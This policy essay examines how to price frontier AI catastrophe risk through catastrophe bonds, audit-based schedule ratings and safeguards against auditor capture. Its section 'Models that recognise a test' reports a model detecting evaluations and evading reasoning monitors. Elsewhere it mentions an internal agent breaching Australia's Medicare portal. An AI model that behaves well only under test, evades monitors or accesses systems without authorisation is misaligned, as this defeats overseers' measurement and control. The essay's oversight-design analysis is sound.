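*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds sponsored by frontier AI developers. It assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6. Multiplying the two gives 8% to 12%, and adding the expected loss gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. The developer pays this coupon, so it corresponds to the spread on an ordinary catastrophe bond.

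The market's multiple already includes the expected loss, so these coupons would have multiples of 5 to 7 by the market's definition. The definition matters when inferring the expected loss from a spread. With a multiple of 5, a 12% spread implies an expected loss of 2.4% by the market's definition and 2% by Reti's. Using Reti's would lower the premium in the worked case from $1.2 billion to $1 billion.

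Reti suggests that five large developers might each pay about $10 million a year. At coupons of 10% to 14%, the combined $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral, which Reti thinks could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. The initial size is based on what developers might be willing to spend rather than on the size of a likely disaster. A $500 million bond could pay out in full after a loss a hundredth as large as the one in the worked case. If the 2% is the annual chance of this smaller loss, and larger losses follow a power law, the right premium for the $50 billion indemnity would be $10 million with an exponent of 1 and $100 million with an exponent of 0.5.

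A safety index based on independent assessments would raise or lower each developer's coupon. A partial precedent is the $600 million bond that an insurers' association in North Carolina sold in 2025, which rewarded measures taken in advance to reduce storm damage. GARP, an association of risk managers, calls that deal the first of its kind after several failed attempts (GARP 2025). For AI, the reward might be too small to matter at first. If each developer had $100 million of collateral and the index could lower its coupon from 14% to 10%, each would save at most $4 million a year. By Reti's own account, frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance.

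The index would also determine much of the pricing. Investors would decide what return they wanted overall, but a formula would set the difference between a safe developer's coupon and a reckless one's. Investors who disagreed with the formula could act on that only by paying more or less for the bond, so an agency would learn more from the bond's trading price than from its coupon.

AI risk bonds, a related design, are meant for harms from current systems, such as confident falsehoods or an AI agent that exploits loopholes in its instructions. Each developer would write its own trigger, and accredited auditors would rate the trigger and the developer's risk management. Investors would demand a higher yield if they disliked either. Victims would be paid from the collateral.

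The mathematical case for these bonds assumes that investors must be equally happy with the bond and a safe asset. If *p* is the chance of a payout that takes all their money, *r* is the safe return including the original stake, *R* is the promised return on the bond and *a* measures dislike of risk, then

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

With a safe return of 4% and a 1% chance of a payout, the spread has to be about 1.9% when *a* is 1 and 3.7% when *a* is 2. An agency that saw a spread of 3.7% and assumed *a* was 1 would estimate the chance of a payout at 1.9%, almost twice the true figure.

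In the model, developers can lower their yields by making harm less likely or by disclosing more, which makes investors less uncertain about what a system will do. Disclosure can have a large effect. The model uses a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, for the system's impact. If the chance of a payout starts at 1%, halving the curve's width reduces it to 0.01%, a drop that covers the whole range in the worked case. But this result depends on the curve's thin tails. If large losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1, halving their scale only halves the probability.

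Letting developers choose their triggers is a more serious weakness. In the model, a trigger that requires a worse disaster lowers the yield because it makes a payout less likely. Investors therefore have no reason to punish a trigger that is too narrow, as supporters expect them to, although victims would object to a bond that almost never pays out. Investors do have reason to object to a vague trigger, because they can't tell when they might lose their money. In an indemnity programme, the government should write the trigger and use the same one for every developer.

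### Would investors discover the risk?

Supporters of AI bonds hope the market would combine information scattered among many investors. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well, because the product is complex, developers know far more than buyers, and someone must make a costly assessment of the risk before the bond can be sold. They conclude that bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits. Beazley's bond supports their argument. Reinsurance News reports that Moody's supplied the risk modelling, and investors had an expected loss for each class before they bid. An agency that divided the final spread by a multiple would mostly recover Moody's estimate.

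A model of AI catastrophe risk would rest largely on expert judgement, perhaps from the same people who sit on the agency's panel, because there are no past disasters to test it against. If those experts put the probability at 0.1% and investors had no better information, the bond's price would appear to confirm the panel's estimate without adding any evidence. Investors who distrusted the model would ask for a higher spread, but the agency could not tell whether they thought 0.1% was too low or simply disliked ambiguity.

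Investors' ignorance also makes it harder to price developers separately. Suppose one developer's true expected loss is 0.5% and another's is 3.5%. Investors who can't tell them apart would treat both as 2%. If bonds were voluntary, the safer developer might not issue one, and investors would then charge the other more. Compulsory bonds would keep both in the market, but investors still wouldn't know which was safer. Beazley reduces this problem by leaving the first $500 million of losses to itself and any other reinsurers, so it still has a reason to be careful. An AI bond that paid from the first dollar would lack that protection.

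AI bonds would also have to pay investors for the risk of losing money when their other investments are falling. A hurricane has little effect on the stock market, which is one reason funds buy catastrophe bonds. An AI catastrophe would probably cause technology shares to crash, and Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the top AI-related companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 index of large American companies since ChatGPT's launch.

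The capital asset pricing model, a textbook formula for the return investors want for bearing market risk, gives a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose a bond has a 2% annual chance of a total loss, and shares fall 30% when it happens. If shares normally vary by about 18% a year and return five percentage points more than safe assets, investors should want about 0.9 percentage points of extra spread. An agency that mistook this extra spread for expected loss would add $450 million to the premium in the worked case. Reti suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. That might make the bonds easier to sell, but investors would still want the coupon to cover the cost of the bet.

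Reti also argues that even a failed sale would be useful, because it would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But this would be weak evidence. If nobody bought a bond with a 14% spread, investors might think the expected loss was far above 2%. Or they might accept an estimate of 0.8% but want a spread of 20 times the expected loss, or 16%, because the risk is so unfamiliar. A badly written trigger or fear of a stock market crash could also deter them. The agency would learn more by asking the investors who declined what spread they would have accepted, and why.

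### A market smaller than the risk

Catastrophe bonds could not cover much of the indemnity in the worked case. The $50 billion payout is about three-quarters of the $67.6 billion in catastrophe bonds of all kinds outstanding in late November 2026, and more than twice the $22 billion issued so far that year, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. It is about 40 times the $1.235 billion of 144A cyber bonds outstanding at the end of 2025. AM Best's *Catastrophe bond market growth accelerates as loss multipliers compress* (2026) reported that the wider market, which includes private deals between investors and insurers, was worth $120 billion at the end of 2025. Separate $50 billion indemnities for five developers would require $250 billion.

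Full collateral makes the cover expensive as well as scarce, since investors must set aside the whole payout for an event that will probably never happen. Trout and colleagues put the bonds' share of cyber cover at only about 0.5%. The lowest spread on any bond in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.95%. Even at that rate, $50 billion of cover would cost $975 million a year, almost 20 times the pure premium at a probability of 0.1%.

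A government that wanted only a price could sponsor a much smaller bond. It could sell $500 million of bonds that paid out whenever the indemnity did, and bear the other 99% of the loss itself. On the line through Beazley's bond, a 0.1% probability would mean a spread of about 5%, so the government would pay $25 million a year. The market could easily absorb a bond of that size, but a developer could also afford to distort its price. Suppose the agency set the premium rate on the indemnity at a fifth of the spread. A developer could secretly pay friendly investors about $10 million a year to buy the whole issue at a spread two percentage points below the market's, and its annual premium would fall by $200 million.

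## Scoring developers' safety practices by audit

An auditor can score a developer's safety practices without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The auditor can inspect the developer's security, safeguards and management, award points for each, and use the total to raise or lower a base premium that someone else has set. Panellists, traders and bond investors find it hard to tell a careful developer from a careless one, because few of them have seen inside the companies. Auditors do see inside, so they should be most useful for making this comparison.

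### Schedules, credits and experience

Insurers can adjust a base premium for one customer in several ways. Schedule rating scores the customer on a list of features, such as the condition of a building and the training of its staff, and converts the total into a percentage adjustment. A loss-control credit is a fixed discount for a single precaution, such as installing sprinklers. Experience rating is based only on the customer's past losses. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Rating plan rules and standards* treats schedule and experience rating as separate plans, and lets insurers use them for businesses but not for personal policies.

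Experience rating usually multiplies the base premium by

M = Z × (actual losses ÷ expected losses) + (1 − Z)

where Z, the credibility, runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the amount of evidence in the customer's record. Suppose the three estimates in the worked case are equally likely to be right, so that the pure premium is $185 million. Ten years without a catastrophe would then have a credibility of only about 0.05, and the premium would fall to about $175 million. An agency that wants to reward careful developers sooner has to score their practices, or count much smaller incidents.

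### The rules for a schedule

American states limit how far a schedule can move a premium. The Washington Administrative Code's *Schedule rating plan rules* and the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Standards for commercial insurance rating plans* both cap the change at 25% in either direction, but the Texas Department of Insurance lists workers' compensation insurers whose schedules go up to 40% either way.

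Washington's list of permitted features includes management's ability to control losses, equipment upkeep, employee training and safety programmes. Several of these call for judgement, so the states also require evidence. In New Jersey, an insurer must inspect the property before changing the premium and keep the inspection reports, photographs and engineers' evaluations on file. The Pennsylvania Compensation Rating Bureau's *Schedule Rating Plan* bars any credit or debit until the insurer has received supporting information. Insurers in Washington must keep their documents for at least three years, even when the inspection led to no change. If a customer who is charged extra asks why, the insurer must say which features raised the price, so that the customer can fix them.

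For a frontier developer, the file would hold test transcripts, security logs and a record of each system's settings on the day of the inspection.

### A narrow adjustment to a very uncertain base

With a cap of 25%, the score can move a $50 million base to anywhere between $37.5 million and $62.5 million. Doubt about the base matters far more:

| Base premium | Best possible score | Worst possible score | Value of a perfect score |
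|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $3.75 million | $6.25 million | $2.5 million a year |
| $50 million | $37.5 million | $62.5 million | $25 million a year |
| $500 million | $375 million | $625 million | $250 million a year |

The best developer on the highest base would pay 60 times as much as the worst developer on the lowest. Audit scores can rank developers, but they cannot settle which base is right. To turn a score of 80 out of 100 into a probability, someone would need to know how often developers that scored 80 had caused catastrophes. The base therefore has to come from models, experts or markets.

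Even the best precedent has a wide margin of error. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years. According to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), this turned out to be within the right order of magnitude, while a government estimate of one in 20,000 did not. An estimate within the right order of magnitude can still be several times too high or too low, an error much larger than a 25% credit.

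The base also determines how much a good score is worth. A possible saving of $2.5 million would hardly affect the plans of companies that, according to Reti, already budget hundreds of millions for safety.

A cap of 25% is probably too tight for AI. The fair premiums for the two inspected developers in the earlier example differed eightfold, but under the cap the careless developer would pay only 1.67 times as much as the careful one. To cover the whole difference, the schedule would have to run from a credit of about 65% to a debit of about 180%. Inspectors would then decide much larger sums, and developers would fight harder over every point.

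Scores can also drift upwards. If five developers, each with a base charge of $50 million a year, all earned the full 25% credit, the programme would collect $187.5 million a year instead of $250 million. A car insurer would soon learn from its claims whether the risk had fallen too, but an AI agency would not. The agency should therefore keep the average adjustment at zero unless its risk model gives a separate reason to lower the base charge.

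### Fire stations, reactors and computer networks

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) has the most detailed schedule, which scores how well American communities can fight fires on a scale from 0 to 105.5. ISO's *Items Considered in the FSRS* allots 50 points to the fire department, 40 to the water supply, 10 to emergency communications and 5.5 to prevention. The largest item, at 30 points, is whether the water system can deliver enough water at representative places in the community. The total puts each community in one of ten classes, and insurers charge less for property in the better ones. A small difference in score can change a community's class. In the North Carolina Office of State Fire Marshal's table, Class 2 starts at 80 points, so a community with 79.99 is in Class 3.

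Two of ISO's rules would suit AI. First, a community must meet minimum criteria before its points count towards the better classes, according to ISO's *Fire Suppression Rating Schedule (FSRS) Overview*. Second, ISO deducts points for "divergence" if the fire department scores much better than the water supply, or the reverse, because even a superb fire department can do little without water.

Similarly, ISO's building code schedule uses more than 1,200 pieces of data to score how well a community adopts and enforces up-to-date codes, according to Trout and colleagues.

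Nuclear liability insurance is a closer parallel to insuring AI catastrophe, because the insurers have hardly any losses to learn from. The NRC told Congress in 2021 that underwriters' judgement is therefore the main factor in the rates. The insurers consider a reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history, and they give credits or charges according to how its record compares with those of other reactors. Their engineers inspect plants partly to collect information for rating, as American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* explains.

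The engineers' findings can change a premium by up to about 40%, but this may be only a modest incentive. In 2019 a site with one reactor paid an average of $987,000 for $450 million of liability cover, so 40% would be about $395,000, a small sum for a power company. Size and location usually affect the premium most, and an operator cannot change either once the plant is running.

Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for strong security. To qualify, customers usually need multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), software that monitors each computer for intruders, and reliable backups.

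### Whether good scores mean fewer losses

A schedule is useful only if customers with better scores later lose less. The clearest evidence comes from cars. *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) found that drivers of cars rated "good" in a side-impact test were 70% less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars rated "poor". The researchers worked for the institute that runs the test, but they checked its ratings against actual deaths, which was possible because such crashes are common.

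The evidence for organisations is more mixed. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared clients' answers to a cybersecurity questionnaire with their insurance claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, by applying secure settings and removing unneeded functions, were roughly six times less likely to have an incident. Multi-factor authentication, which insurers often require, reduced the likelihood by a factor of only 1.4. The clients described their own controls, and companies that harden their systems are probably careful in other ways. Still, the comparison suggests that the controls insurers reward most readily may not be the most effective.

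Verisk, which runs the fire schedule, tells insurers that communities with better fire classes have lower property losses, but it also sells the scores. For building codes, Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by the National Institute of Building Sciences that adopting modern codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. This is a good argument for the codes, but it doesn't show that communities with higher scores suffer less damage. In nuclear power, Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, presents evidence that premiums are related to measures of plant safety. This could be because premiums made plants safer, because safer plants earned lower premiums, or both.

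Trout and colleagues put more weight on the results of cyber insurers. They sort the 20 largest by loss ratio, which is claims and legal costs divided by premiums. The gap between the average ratios of the best five and the worst five widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. They argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain such large differences, and that insurers must also be reducing losses by selecting customers carefully, requiring controls and giving advice.

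Ranking insurers by loss ratio produces a gap between the best and the worst even if all of them are equally skilled. If the 20 insurers' loss ratios differed only by luck, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, the best five would average about 53 points lower than the worst five. A year with more large claims would widen the gap without any change in skill. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by charging more, without preventing any attacks.

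The evidence would be stronger if the same insurers came out ahead year after year. There is a hint of this, since Beazley and Corvus, which combine insurance with extensive security services, report low loss ratios. Trout and colleagues also cite a survey in which cyber losses at insured German businesses rose by about 70% over four years, against 250% across the economy. But insurers may have accepted businesses that were already better run. A proper test of a schedule would score individual companies and then compare their later losses, as Teoh and Lund did with cars.

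### Standards, tests and ratings for AI in 2026

AIUC-1 is the AI standard most like an insurer's schedule. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout, first released it in 2025. A company earns the certificate by passing an audit and reaching set scores in tests that an outside party repeats every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter.

Other standards are less specific than AIUC-1, which requires particular safeguards against false statements by AI models, such as filters that check answers against sources. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, only recommends such measures in its AI framework. ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (not the insurers' ISO), does not mention false statements. It directs organisations to define and document how they verify their systems,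 which a company could do without improving them.

AIUC-1 would be unsuitable for pricing a frontier developer's risk, because it covers businesses that deploy AI agents and omits controls for the companies that supply the models. A business could get a perfect score for its customer service agent even if the developer of the underlying model left it open to theft. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI would be a better starting point, because it applies to the developers.

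Outside experts graded seven companies for the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, and the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. No company scored above a D for existential safety, so the grades differed least in the category most relevant to catastrophe risk. The experts relied mainly on public documents and companies' answers to a survey. An agency could use such grades to decide which companies to inspect first, but should not use them to set premiums.

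Trout and colleagues would also use tests in place of loss data. In a performance evaluation, testers run a system many times under realistic conditions and record how often it fails. In red teaming, they attack the system to find out how badly it can fail. Trout and colleagues' pricing formula multiplies the severity and probability of failure by the amount of use, then adjusts for the system's features, its sector and the chance of many losses at once.

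Testing works well for estimating common failures. If an agent gives wrong refunds in 12 of 1,000 trials, an insurer can estimate next year's wrong refunds. Catastrophic failures are too rare to estimate this way. A system that passes 1,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a rate of one in ten million, which no ordinary test would detect, would mean about 100 failures in a billion runs.

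Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A pricing agency could use those audit reports instead of sending its own auditors, although their usefulness would depend largely on who hires the auditor. Annual audits are also infrequent for a company that may release several models between them.

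### A sample schedule for a frontier developer

A schedule under the usual 25% cap might look like this. The percentages are invented.

| Feature | Largest credit or debit | Evidence for the full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | 6% | Hired attackers fail to copy a model in a test that the staff did not expect |
| Safeguards against misuse | 6% | Testers posing as customers rarely get dangerous help, even in long conversations |
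| Control of internal agents | 6% | Monitors catch and stop nearly all planted misbehaviour |
| Detection and reporting of incidents | 4% | Staff find planted incidents within a day and report them within three |
| Power to stop a release | 3% | Records show that safety staff have delayed a release |

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A developer with poor security therefore has little protection against misuse, even if its safeguards are good. Testers should try long conversations because, as Trout and colleagues note, a model that refuses the first dangerous request often complies by the tenth.

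Internal agents need a separate item in the schedule because the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A schedule that covered only public models would have missed this problem. The schedule also includes an item on incidents because that breach took a long time to detect.

The power to stop a release has the lowest weight because a developer can easily write it into a policy and never use it. Trout and colleagues might weight it more heavily, because they think some of the most useful information an underwriter can gather is who manages AI risk, what those people understand and what authority they have.

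The schedule leaves out false statements and copyright, although both matter to ordinary insurers, because neither is likely to cause a $50 billion loss.

Adding up the points can hide a serious weakness. Suppose theft, misuse and runaway agents each account for a third of a 0.1% annual risk. A developer halves the risk of theft and misuse but doubles the risk from its agents. The total risk is still 0.1%, but the developer would get a 6% discount for two full credits and one full debit. A possible remedy, based on ISO's deduction for divergence, is to allow no overall credit while any of the three main items is in debit.

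### Buying points without reducing risk

Developers will look for the credits that are cheapest to earn. On a $50 million base, each percentage point of credit is worth $500,000 a year. If a new policy document costs $200,000 and earns a 3% credit, it pays for itself within two months. If protecting the weights against a foreign intelligence service costs $100 million and earns 6%, the developer saves $3 million a year and needs more than 30 years to recover the cost. Even on a $500 million base, that would take more than three years.

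An agency should make the most important precautions conditions of cover, as ISO does with its minimum criteria, and use the schedule to reward developers that go further. It should give little or no credit for documents. Trout raises the possibility that outside verification of AI will "devolve into box-ticking exercises", which would happen if auditors read written policies instead of testing systems.

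Unannounced inspections make it harder for a developer to tidy up before an audit. Cyber insurers already scan customers' systems continuously from the outside, and an agency could similarly test public models through ordinary customer accounts. It would need the right to inspect weights and internal agents without warning. Inspectors also need a way to make managers act on their findings. Trout describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own inspection body, once brought about the dismissal of a utility's two top executives by sharing its unheeded warnings with the company's board and the NRC.

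The schedule also has to change often. Trout and colleagues think ISO 42001 will probably be revised every five years. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, it will double 15 times between revisions. With quarterly revisions, however, a developer's score may change even when its practices haven't. Pennsylvania's plan forbids insurers to change a credit during a policy's term unless the customer agrees. An AI agency could follow that rule for most items and make an exception for newly discovered weaknesses that a developer has failed to fix by a deadline.

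### Models that recognise a test

A developer's models may detect that they are being tested even when an unannounced inspection surprises its staff. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model, reports more signs than before that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

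Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.4%. If the next model recognises 95% of tests but is otherwise the same, they will measure 0.1%. The schedule would reward the developer for a fourfold improvement in safety, although only the model's ability to spot tests had improved.

In principle, the testers could correct for this by dividing the measured rate by the share of tests that the model failed to recognise. They would have to estimate that share partly from the model's written reasoning, which is less reliable if the model can evade monitors. Examining the model's internal activity might help, but Trout and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how reliable the available tools are.

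Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Auditors could similarly examine a random sample of an AI model's real work, with protection for customers' privacy, and compare its behaviour there with its behaviour in tests. The agency could refuse credit for test results when the two differed.

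It is safer still to score controls that do not depend on the model's good behaviour. An inspector who checks whether an agent's computer can reach the internet will get the same answer even if the model recognises the inspection. Trout and colleagues make a similar distinction between defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Some defences block certain attacks by design, while others try to spot them and can fail against an inventive attacker. Trout and colleagues think underwriters should charge less when a system uses the first kind.

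### Credit for outcomes

Safety results are harder to fake than safety practices, and nuclear insurers reward good results with refunds. They set aside about 75% of each premium for ten years, then return part of it depending on the whole industry's claims. The NRC reports that by 2019 they had returned more than $782 million, about 62% of the money set aside from 1957 to 2008.

A refund that depended on avoiding catastrophes would not work as well for AI. If five developers each had an independent 1% annual risk of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 61% chance that all five would go ten years without one and get their money back. The delay would also weaken the incentive, because a refund of $37.5 million in ten years is worth about $25 million today at an interest rate of 4%.

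Smaller incidents, such as an agent's unauthorised access to a computer, happen often enough to give quicker feedback. Suppose a typical developer has four a year and the agency gives the record a credibility of 0.3. Under the experience-rating formula, a developer with a $50 million base would pay $35 million if it had no incidents and $65 million if it had eight. But this also rewards developers for failing to notice incidents or for hiding them.

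The agency could get round this by secretly staging incidents. Suppose it stages ten at each of two developers. The first finds and reports nine of them, along with six real incidents, which suggests that it had about seven real incidents in all. The second reports only two of the staged incidents and two real ones, which suggests that it had about ten real incidents. The second developer should pay more, although it reported fewer. It also could not safely hide real incidents, because its staff would not know which ones the agency had staged.

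## Capture of agencies, panels, auditors and index makers

Secretly staged incidents make it harder for a developer to fool an auditor, but they don't help against capture, where the auditor would rather not catch the developer. Several other failings can look just like capture from outside.

Suppose an estimate in the worked case drops from 0.1% to 0.05%, which saves the developer $25 million a year. The cause may be an honest error, but honest errors raise estimates as often as they lower them, and people correct them once they are pointed out. It may be corruption, where the developer pays for a particular result, or manipulation, where the developer fools the price setter. It may also be capture, where the price setter gives the developer the benefit of the doubt whenever the evidence is unclear. A captured price setter can do this without taking a bribe and while believing everything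 it writes. Lowering each of the four probabilities in the event tree by 16% halves the premium, and no reviewer could prove that the first one should have been 20% rather than 16.8%.

Capture can also push prices up. Established developers would gain if the price setter overcharged newcomers, who have shorter safety records and fewer contacts in government.

### Five routes

A developer can gain influence by paying the price setter, choosing it, controlling the information it needs or employing its staff later. It can also benefit from belonging to a small field in which most people share its assumptions. How far each route is open depends on who sets the price:

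| Route | Agency | Expert panel | Auditor | Index maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Mostly closed if a fixed levy funds it | Open if members also consult for developers | Wide open if the developer pays | Open if it sells advice to the firms it grades |
| Appointment | Open through politicians | Open through whoever picks the members | Wide open if the developer chooses | Mostly closed, since it appoints itself |
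| Information | Mostly closed if it has a legal right to records | Depends on what the agency passes on | Open without a legal right | Wide open if it relies on voluntary answers |
| Next job | Wide open | Open | Open | Open |
| Shared outlook | Open | Wide open | Open | Open |

Developers can capture an agency through politics and through jobs. They can lobby the legislators who set its budget, and they can lobby the president, who may be able to dismiss its head. The agency's inspectors would need skills that developers also hire for, and an inspector who hopes to work for a developer may be lenient with it even if no one has promised a job.

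Appointment matters most for a panel. Many experts have already published their views, so whoever picks the members can lower the price without changing anyone's estimate. In the worked case, replacing the expert who estimates 1% with a second who estimates 0.01% cuts the mean from 0.37% to 0.04% and the premium from $185 million to $20 million.

The maker of a safety index can publish without anyone's permission, but a company that dislikes its grade can stop answering the index maker's questionnaire. If the index also set a premium, each change in its method could be worth millions, and developers would lobby over those changes.

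The field is small, so an agency that wanted a panel with no ties to developers or insurers would have to pass over many of the people who know the subject best. The 37 people listed on Trout and colleagues' report include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers, brokers, a certifier and a catastrophe modelling firm. They don't all agree, and being listed does not mean endorsing all the report's claims. A shared outlook could also make a panel's estimates too high, for example if effective altruists dominated it.

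A prediction market is fairly well protected from capture through payment, appointments and jobs, because nobody hires the traders and a trader who understates a developer's risk loses money. Developers can still influence the price through information and expert opinion, since traders learn about incidents only when developers disclose them and read the same experts as everyone else. Someone also has to decide whether a covered catastrophe has happened, and developers could capture that person. A catastrophe bond is exposed to capture through payment and appointments if the developer hires the firm that models the bond's expected loss.

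### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that letting companies choose and pay their auditors corrupts audits, and that a government can fix this, comes from factories in India. From 1996 the state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who were supposed to measure their emissions three times a year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably did not take all the readings.

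*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, in which each plant had a randomly assigned auditor who was paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

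Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Plants also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, although capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces that estimate by almost half. Gujarat adopted the reforms in 2015.

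Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, which no longer chose and paid their own auditors. This makes it unlikely that the old reports were wrong because the auditors were incompetent, or that the new reports differed only because the new system had attracted better firms.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, whatever the rechecks found.

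An AI agency could copy most of this for test results. Suppose an auditor reports that testers defeated a model's safeguards in 6 of 200 attempts, but a second team repeats the test on a stored copy of the model and succeeds in 20 of 200. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But the agency could not recheck an estimated probability of catastrophe this way, because nobody can measure the true figure. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year, far more than frontier AI is likely to have soon.

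The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. A premium that rises steadily with risk would also give safer developers a reason to improve.

### What credit ratings add

Credit ratings resemble catastrophe estimates more than pollution readings do, because they predict rare events whose true probability nobody can observe. Most companies that issue bonds pay for their own ratings, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) examines what happened when S&P began charging issuers. Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier and had been giving the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did. After S&P switched, the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth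 of a category on average, and only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. One possible reason is that paying clients share more information. If so, a price setter that stopped taking payment from the companies it assesses could learn less about them.

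Later evidence is less favorable to the rating agencies. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, examined loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. These loans are a good parallel to a premium based on a score. On a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney arranged in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, but a further drop to A− would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. Agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost the borrower more. A one-standard-deviation increase in that cost made a downgrade in any given quarter 26% less likely than average, and the effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients.

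Herpfer and Maturana checked whether borrowers hiding bad news could explain the pattern. They found the same pattern after a crash in commodity prices, when everyone could see that the affected companies were in trouble. The median downgrade in their data would have cost the borrower $520,000 a year, and halving the estimate in the worked case is worth 48 times as much.

Their method could also help detect capture when no single estimate looks wrong. An agency could ask an independent second panel to estimate the same developers' risks. Capture is more likely if the official estimates fall furthest below the second panel's for the developers with the most to lose from a high figure. If they are lower by about the same proportion for every developer, the panels may just have different outlooks. With only a handful of developers, though, it would take years to tell such a pattern from chance.

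Competition among rating agencies seems to have made their ratings worse. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings grew from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that where Fitch had a larger share, ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher and predicted default less well. Companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large one. Fitch did not choose its industries at random, but Becker and Milbourn found no sign that it had grown fastest where defaults were hardest to predict.

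### Licensed verifiers or insurers

Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that private regulators compete to oversee AI companies. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, license private regulators that can achieve them, and require AI companies to buy services from one of them. Hadfield and Clark think that legislatures are too slow to turn goals into technical rules, and that leaving the rules to industry takes decisions about values away from elected governments. Competition would reward regulators for inventing better tools to monitor AI, and Hadfield and Clark doubt public agencies would build such tools. A private regulator could also work in many countries at once. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee.

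The proposal for private regulators depends on the government noticing when one of them fails. The government could notice failures that lead to frequent harms, such as fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI system approves, but not failures to guard against a catastrophe with an annual probability of 0.1%, because a lax regulator and a strict one would probably both go decades without one. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study that models markets for private regulators, also raises the question of whether start-up regulators would "avoid buyout from AI companies".

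American legislators are already acting on similar ideas. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Connecticut has created a pilot programme for up to five private verifiers, and California passed a law in September 2026 that lets verifiers earn a state designation. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require large developers to have a licensed verifier assess them every six months.

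Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would typically choose and pay the licensed private verifiers, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can shop around for a lenient one. The government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but it would need expertise to judge their work, and the reason for using private verifiers was that it lacked that expertise.

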